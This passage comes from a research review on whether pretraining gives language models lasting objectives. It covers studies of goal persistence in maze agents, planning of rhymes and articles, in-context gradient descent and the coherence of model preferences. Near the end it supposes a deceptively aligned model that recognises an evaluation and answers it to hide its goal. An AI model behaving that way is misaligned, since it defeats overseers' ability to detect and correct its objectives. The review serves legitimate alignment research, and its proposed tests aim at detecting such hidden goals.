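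The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 276 pairs, including colors and shapes the agent had never seen, and ran 100 episodes with each. Training had never required an agent to choose between most of these objects, but its choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, the scores predicted which object it favored in its other choices about 90% of the time.

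An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still liked blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross developed a stronger preference for red, but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its existing preference for red already helped it pursue the red cross, so it had less need to learn a preference for the shape.

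To predict such preferences from an agent's training history, Brown and Young introduced "latent policy gradients". This method represents what an agent values by ten numbers, far fewer than the network's 4.8 million parameters, and simulates how training would change them. An object with value v attracts the agent, when the only alternative is to reach nothing, with probability

P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

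In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape, which all start at zero. Training on an object raises its color and shape equally until their sum reaches 4, at which point the agent goes for it 98% of the time:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
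| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, the later training doesn't lower the value of blue or diamonds, so both remain. In the third row, red is already worth 2 when training on the red cross begins. The red cross needs only 2 more points, and its shape gets one of them. Reversing the order gives the last row, where the agent values crosses more than diamonds.

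The full method also allows for agents learning some features faster than others and confusing one feature with another. Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents, then measured how far the predictions diverged from the agents' actual choices. The average divergence was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 0.204, and one that used both stages but ignored their order scored 0.153. Including the earlier stage therefore made the predictions much better, but the order of the stages usually added little.

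These agents all had the same kind of network, learning method and task, and the researchers trained each one with a single random seed. The goals are also preferences inferred from behavior, so they don't show that the network had a separate part for storing a goal.

The results apply only partly to pretraining. The maze agents kept their preference for blue diamonds because the second stage of training had none, so the agents never had to learn to avoid them. In ordinary pretraining, the loss formula stays the same throughout and developers usually shuffle the text, so most kinds of document keep coming back. If a model learns something early that makes it worse at predicting poetry, training on later poems can correct it. The results apply more closely to the change from pretraining to fine-tuning, when developers replace one training goal with another and stop testing much of what the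 model learned before.

The agents' preference lasted because later training neither used it nor penalized it. This explanation is simpler than Hubinger's, since the agents didn't understand training or behave well to protect the preference. A base model could keep an unneeded aim in the same way, without being deceptive, as long as the aim never made its predictions worse.

### Whether an objective has become fixed in pretraining

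None of these experiments shows an objective that formed early in pretraining and then resisted change. To show one, researchers would first need a way to identify a base model's objective without relying on its loss. They could then train pairs of models that differed only in the first few percent of their training text and test whether the models pursued different objectives at the end. The PolyPythias runs don't provide this test, because each seed changes the starting weights and the order of the text throughout training.

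To show that a goal had hardened in Hubinger's sense, the researchers would have to find that the goal stopped responding to the loss once the model understood its training, and that the model predicted well because of this understanding. Finding a habit that persisted would not be enough, since the maze agents also had such habits.

If a model develops an objective during pretraining, the order of learning gives some reason to expect a prediction objective first. The loss measures prediction from the first step, while the model probably learns what it would need for deception late in training. But this doesn't settle which version of prediction the model would aim at. An early version that matched the others on all the training text could last until the end of training.

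## Experiments on planning and goals inside pretrained models

If pretraining gives a model an objective, the trained network should show signs of it. The model might prepare for words it has yet to write, adjust something internally to meet a standard, or favor the same outcomes whatever the prompt. Researchers have looked for all three signs, but often in chatbots, whose behavior may come from training after pretraining.

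### Preparing for later words

Wu and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn to prepare information for later tokens, though this helped a small model only slightly on real text. Transformers learn to prepare even when doing so is seldom useful. In one version of an artificial task, the network needed the sum over the previous ten numbers only 1% of the time, so about 90% of what it prepared went unused. Where the sum was needed, its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a network whose training could not reward preparation.

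Wu and colleagues also measured how much computing information for later predictions reduced a base model's accuracy on the current token. The model had GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters. They froze it and trained a second network that could read the model's internal results from earlier tokens but had to predict only the current token. The second network's loss was 3.26 nats, against 3.28 for the original, so computing information for later predictions raised the original's loss by about 0.02 nats.

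How far ahead a network computes also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial tasks and measured how much their internal activity revealed about later tokens. On strings from an artificial grammar, the activity mostly held information about the next few tokens. On a task that required finding a path, it held much more information about distant steps, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

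### Planned rhymes

Rhyming poetry is a convenient test of planning because the end of one line restricts a word several tokens later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot, completes a couplet about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

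The researchers translated the network's activity into "features", each of which usually responds to a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The rest of the line changed to suit the new ending.

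Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, either their method missed these features or the model didn't plan.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through much more than pretraining, so these results don't show where its planning came from. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base and chat versions of nearly every one. They steered a model by averaging its internal activity over first lines that rhymed with one word, subtracting the average for another rhyme, and adding 1.5 times the difference at a single token. Steering changed Gemma2 9B's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

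To test whether the earlier words in a line led up to its rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. Steering also worked in base models, though it was much less effective in the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly to begin with. Chat versions generally rhymed better and scored higher on the planning measures. Pretraining therefore seems to be enough for this kind of planning, and later training strengthens it.

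When answering questions, the models also prepared for the noun in the answer before writing it. Steering a model from "eye" toward "heart" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. Maar and colleagues saw this effect in all 23 models.

### How much the plan shapes the line

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a more skeptical conclusion about rhymes. They require a plan to cause the model both to produce the planned word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that make the planned word fit (backward planning).

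The main experiments used chat versions of Qwen-3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant" next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did well on such examples, while the smallest models always chose "a". Features for the planned noun were active before the model wrote the article. Turning these features off made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five made "an" more likely in models that had chosen wrongly.

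When writing couplets, the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and steering it toward a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time. But the words it wrote under steering made the new rhyme no more likely than its original words did. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models plan forward but show little backward planning for rhymes.

The two studies may disagree partly because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in the prompt and kept steering the model while they compared the two sets of words. If steering alone was enough to produce the new rhyme, it could have hidden a small contribution from the words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model had to rely on what remained of the second line, which should make their test more sensitive to weak backward planning.

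Hanna and Ameisen separately compared planning in base and chat versions of Qwen-3. The base versions did slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", but the chat versions did much better on sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because only one dog remains. The base models often wrote "are" and then gave the correct number, so they could do the subtraction but didn't use its result early enough to choose the right verb. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the chat models did better because their later training included a lot of math.

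A model can also contain information about a later word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the upcoming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break. The classifiers' accuracy rose with model size in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, in up to 63% of attempts at the most effective layer. Replacing the activity at the last word of the first line made most of the models switch. Those models seem to get the rhyme from that word as they write, rather than from a plan stored at the line break.

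Ma and Rui don't specify whether they used base or chat versions. But Maar and colleagues could steer both versions of Gemma3 27B at the line break, so this mechanism probably forms during pretraining.

The experiments on rhymes and articles don't suggest that models have a general planner. In the chat version of Gemma2 9B, two attention heads (small units that copy information between positions) accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets, but these heads did little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen also found separate mechanisms for separate tasks. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's classifiers predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guesses based on word frequencies.

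Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining only weakly encourages models to plan backward, because the training text supplies the correct article, such as "an", even if the model fails to predict it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes, so this training may reward planning more.

### Gradient descent inside a network

A network can prepare for a rhyme without optimizing anything. The most direct evidence of learned optimization comes from in-context learning. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) that a transformer can learn from the examples in its prompt by running a version of gradient descent internally, without changing its weights.

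Suppose a prompt shows that 1 goes with 2 and that 2 goes with 4, then asks what goes with 3. One method is to look for a number w such that multiplying each input by w gives its answer. The error to minimize is

E(w) = ½ · [(w · 1 − 2)² + (w · 2 − 4)²]

If w starts at 0, the slope of the error is −(1 · 2 + 2 · 4) = −10. A step of size 0.2 against the slope moves w to 2, so the prediction for 3 is 2 · 3 = 6.

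A simplified attention layer can reach this answer without ever storing w. It multiplies each earlier answer by its own input and by the new input, adds the results, and scales the total:

0.2 · (2 · 1 · 3 + 4 · 2 · 3) = 6

von Oswald and colleagues showed that one such layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, and they reported finding this construction in transformers they had trained. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), they extended the idea to next-token prediction. They hypothesized that a network builds a temporary model of the sequence it is reading and improves this model as each token arrives.

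*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) later confirmed part of this by proving that, when the data meets a certain condition, next-token training produces a transformer that takes one gradient step on a least-squares problem like the one above. It also proved that in general the trained transformer does not perform ordinary gradient descent on this problem.

These results concern transformers trained on simple mathematical data, not base models trained on the web. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, called the evidence "overwhelming" for simple supervised tasks, but found very little research on more complex ones. It also called for better ways to distinguish learned optimization from other kinds of in-context learning. The example shows why this is difficult, since the attention layer's calculation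 is a step of gradient descent but also just a weighted sum of earlier answers. Calling it a search for the best w adds little when the network takes only one step.

### Why fitting the prompt is not a goal about the world

Running gradient descent internally would not by itself give a base model a world-outcome objective. In the example, the error depends only on w and the numbers in the prompt. The procedure adjusts w to fit those numbers, then uses it to make a prediction. It doesn't compute what would happen after the network answered "6" instead of "7", so it can't select an answer for its consequences. When the next prompt contains different examples, the network fits a new w.

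A more powerful version of this procedure would only be better at finding patterns in the prompt. To pursue an outcome in the world, the network would also have to predict the effects of its possible outputs and choose an output based on those predictions.

The internal objective can still differ from accurate prediction. Suppose a prompt adds a third pair that matches 3 with 60 because of a typing error. The least-squares value of w rises from 2 to about 13.6, so the prediction for 4 becomes about 54 instead of 8. A network that always minimized squared error would predict badly on text with many such errors. Minimizing squared error on the prompt's data is therefore a proxy for accurate prediction that works well for some kinds of data and poorly for others. The 2024 proof similarly shows that the learned procedure recovers the true distribution only if the data meets a stronger condition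 than the one that produces the gradient step.

### Testing for lasting preferences

A model with a world-outcome objective should favor some outcomes across many unrelated prompts. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, then tried to summarize each model's choices by giving every outcome a single score. The scores predicted the choices better in larger models. The researchers concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

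In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this claim more stringently. They took 100 of these outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A made-up example is a series of laws that give people more and more freedom to criticize their government. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when the alternative is the same.

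GLM-4.5 Base, a model with no training beyond pretraining, passed this test in only 10.1% of cases. Seven different values in random order would pass about once in 5,000 tries, so the base model's choices were still far from random. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a version with further training, passed in 79.5% of cases when it answered without written reasoning. The base model showed a statistically clear upward trend more often than the hybrid, in 87.4% of cases compared with 79.1%.

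The gap between 10.1% and 79.5% probably exaggerates the difference in coherence, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to the answers and the other models by the answers they chose. A tiny dip in probability is enough to fail the test, but it may not change which answer a model chooses. When scored by its choices, a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass, because its score would never fall.

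The link between coherence and scale is also in dispute. Without written reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed in 25.3% of cases, the middle one in 54.1% and the largest in 41.3%. But *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which tested choices between realistic tasks, found more coherent preferences in more capable models. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right.

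### Comparing base and further-trained models

Base models' questionnaire answers may have nothing to do with values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Qwen3-8B-Base chose the same answer option on at least 94.9% of questions in every set. Ajayi and colleagues showed each pair of outcomes in both orders, so a model that always chose the same position would not appear to prefer either outcome.

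A base model may also fail to understand that it is supposed to make a judgment. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) included a basic check in which a model had to score real texts above scrambled ones. Base models with 12 billion parameters failed this check on every task. A chat model may do better on a test like this only because later training taught it to follow the instructions.

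Later training can push different models toward different values. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Instruction tuning made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to put personal preferences first, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved toward cultural norms.

Some leanings from pretraining survive later training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models, which are language models trained to score answers. It compared how strongly they favored words about agency (such as ability and ambition) and communion (such as warmth and cooperation). Reward models built on Gemma differed from those built on Llama, and the gap narrowed early in training but never closed. A similar gap remained in other reward models after training on more than 630,000 examples of which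 answer was better.

This is good evidence that pretraining can have lasting effects on what a model favors, but much weaker evidence that the model has a goal. A model can score friendly words highly because of how they appeared in its training text, without planning to make the world friendlier.

Tests of goal-directed behavior usually give the model a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models applied their abilities to assigned tasks, and found that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four composite tasks. This suggests that the tendency to apply its abilities fully is a general property of a model, but not that the model would pursue anything without an assigned task.

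The coin test by Marks and colleagues remains the clearest contrast between a base model and the chatbot made from it. Only the chatbot consistently favored the side of the coin that led to a task it preferred.

### What the findings imply for each kind of objective

| Finding | Models tested | Objective it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Networks prepare information for later tokens | Base | Pure prediction, because the preparation lowers the loss on the training text |
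| Models plan rhymes and articles | Base and chat | Pure prediction or a data-tied proxy, because a good rhyme is also a likely one |
| Networks fit a temporary model to the prompt | Small transformers trained on mathematical data | Pure prediction where the fit predicts well, and a data-tied proxy where it does not |
| Models make consistent choices between outcomes | Mostly chat, with a few base | World outcome, but weakly, because the choices may only reflect patterns in text |

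None of these experiments separates the three kinds of objective in a base model, but an extended version of the coin test could begin to. Researchers would write documents stating that a fair coin decides which of two continuations comes next, and they would vary the pair of continuations. One pair might differ only in how predictable the text is, another only in how typical it sounds, and a third only in what happens to the world.

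A model that aims only at accuracy on the current token should give each side of the coin a 50% probability in every pair. A model that maximizes its long-run accuracy might favor the side that leads to easier text, and a model that aims at plausibility might favor the more typical story. A model with an objective about outcomes in the world should favor the same outcome in diaries, business reports and computer logs. The researchers would have to swap heads and tails, in case the model favors one of those words regardless of the outcome. They would also need to know how coin flips turn out in similar human writing, because storytellers don't choose results at random.

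Detecting a small lean would require many prompts. If a model's probabilities varied across prompts for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over 1,600 independent prompts would have a standard error of 0.25 points. That is small enough to detect a lean of one point.

A deceptively aligned model could recognize the test and answer 50% on purpose, so researchers would have to measure the network's internals to settle the question. They would look for a representation of an outcome that stays active across unrelated prompts, then suppress it, as they did with the planned rhymes. If the model predicts well only because doing so helps bring about that outcome, suppressing the representation should make its predictions worse even on recipes and weather reports. Suppressing an ordinary concept should mostly worsen predictions on text about that concept.

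Researchers would also need to test the method on models whose objectives they already know. They could train several small models, each with a different kind of objective, and ask a second team to identify the objectives without being told which model was which. If the second team could not find a planted goal, its failure to find one in an ordinary base model would be very little evidence that the model had none.
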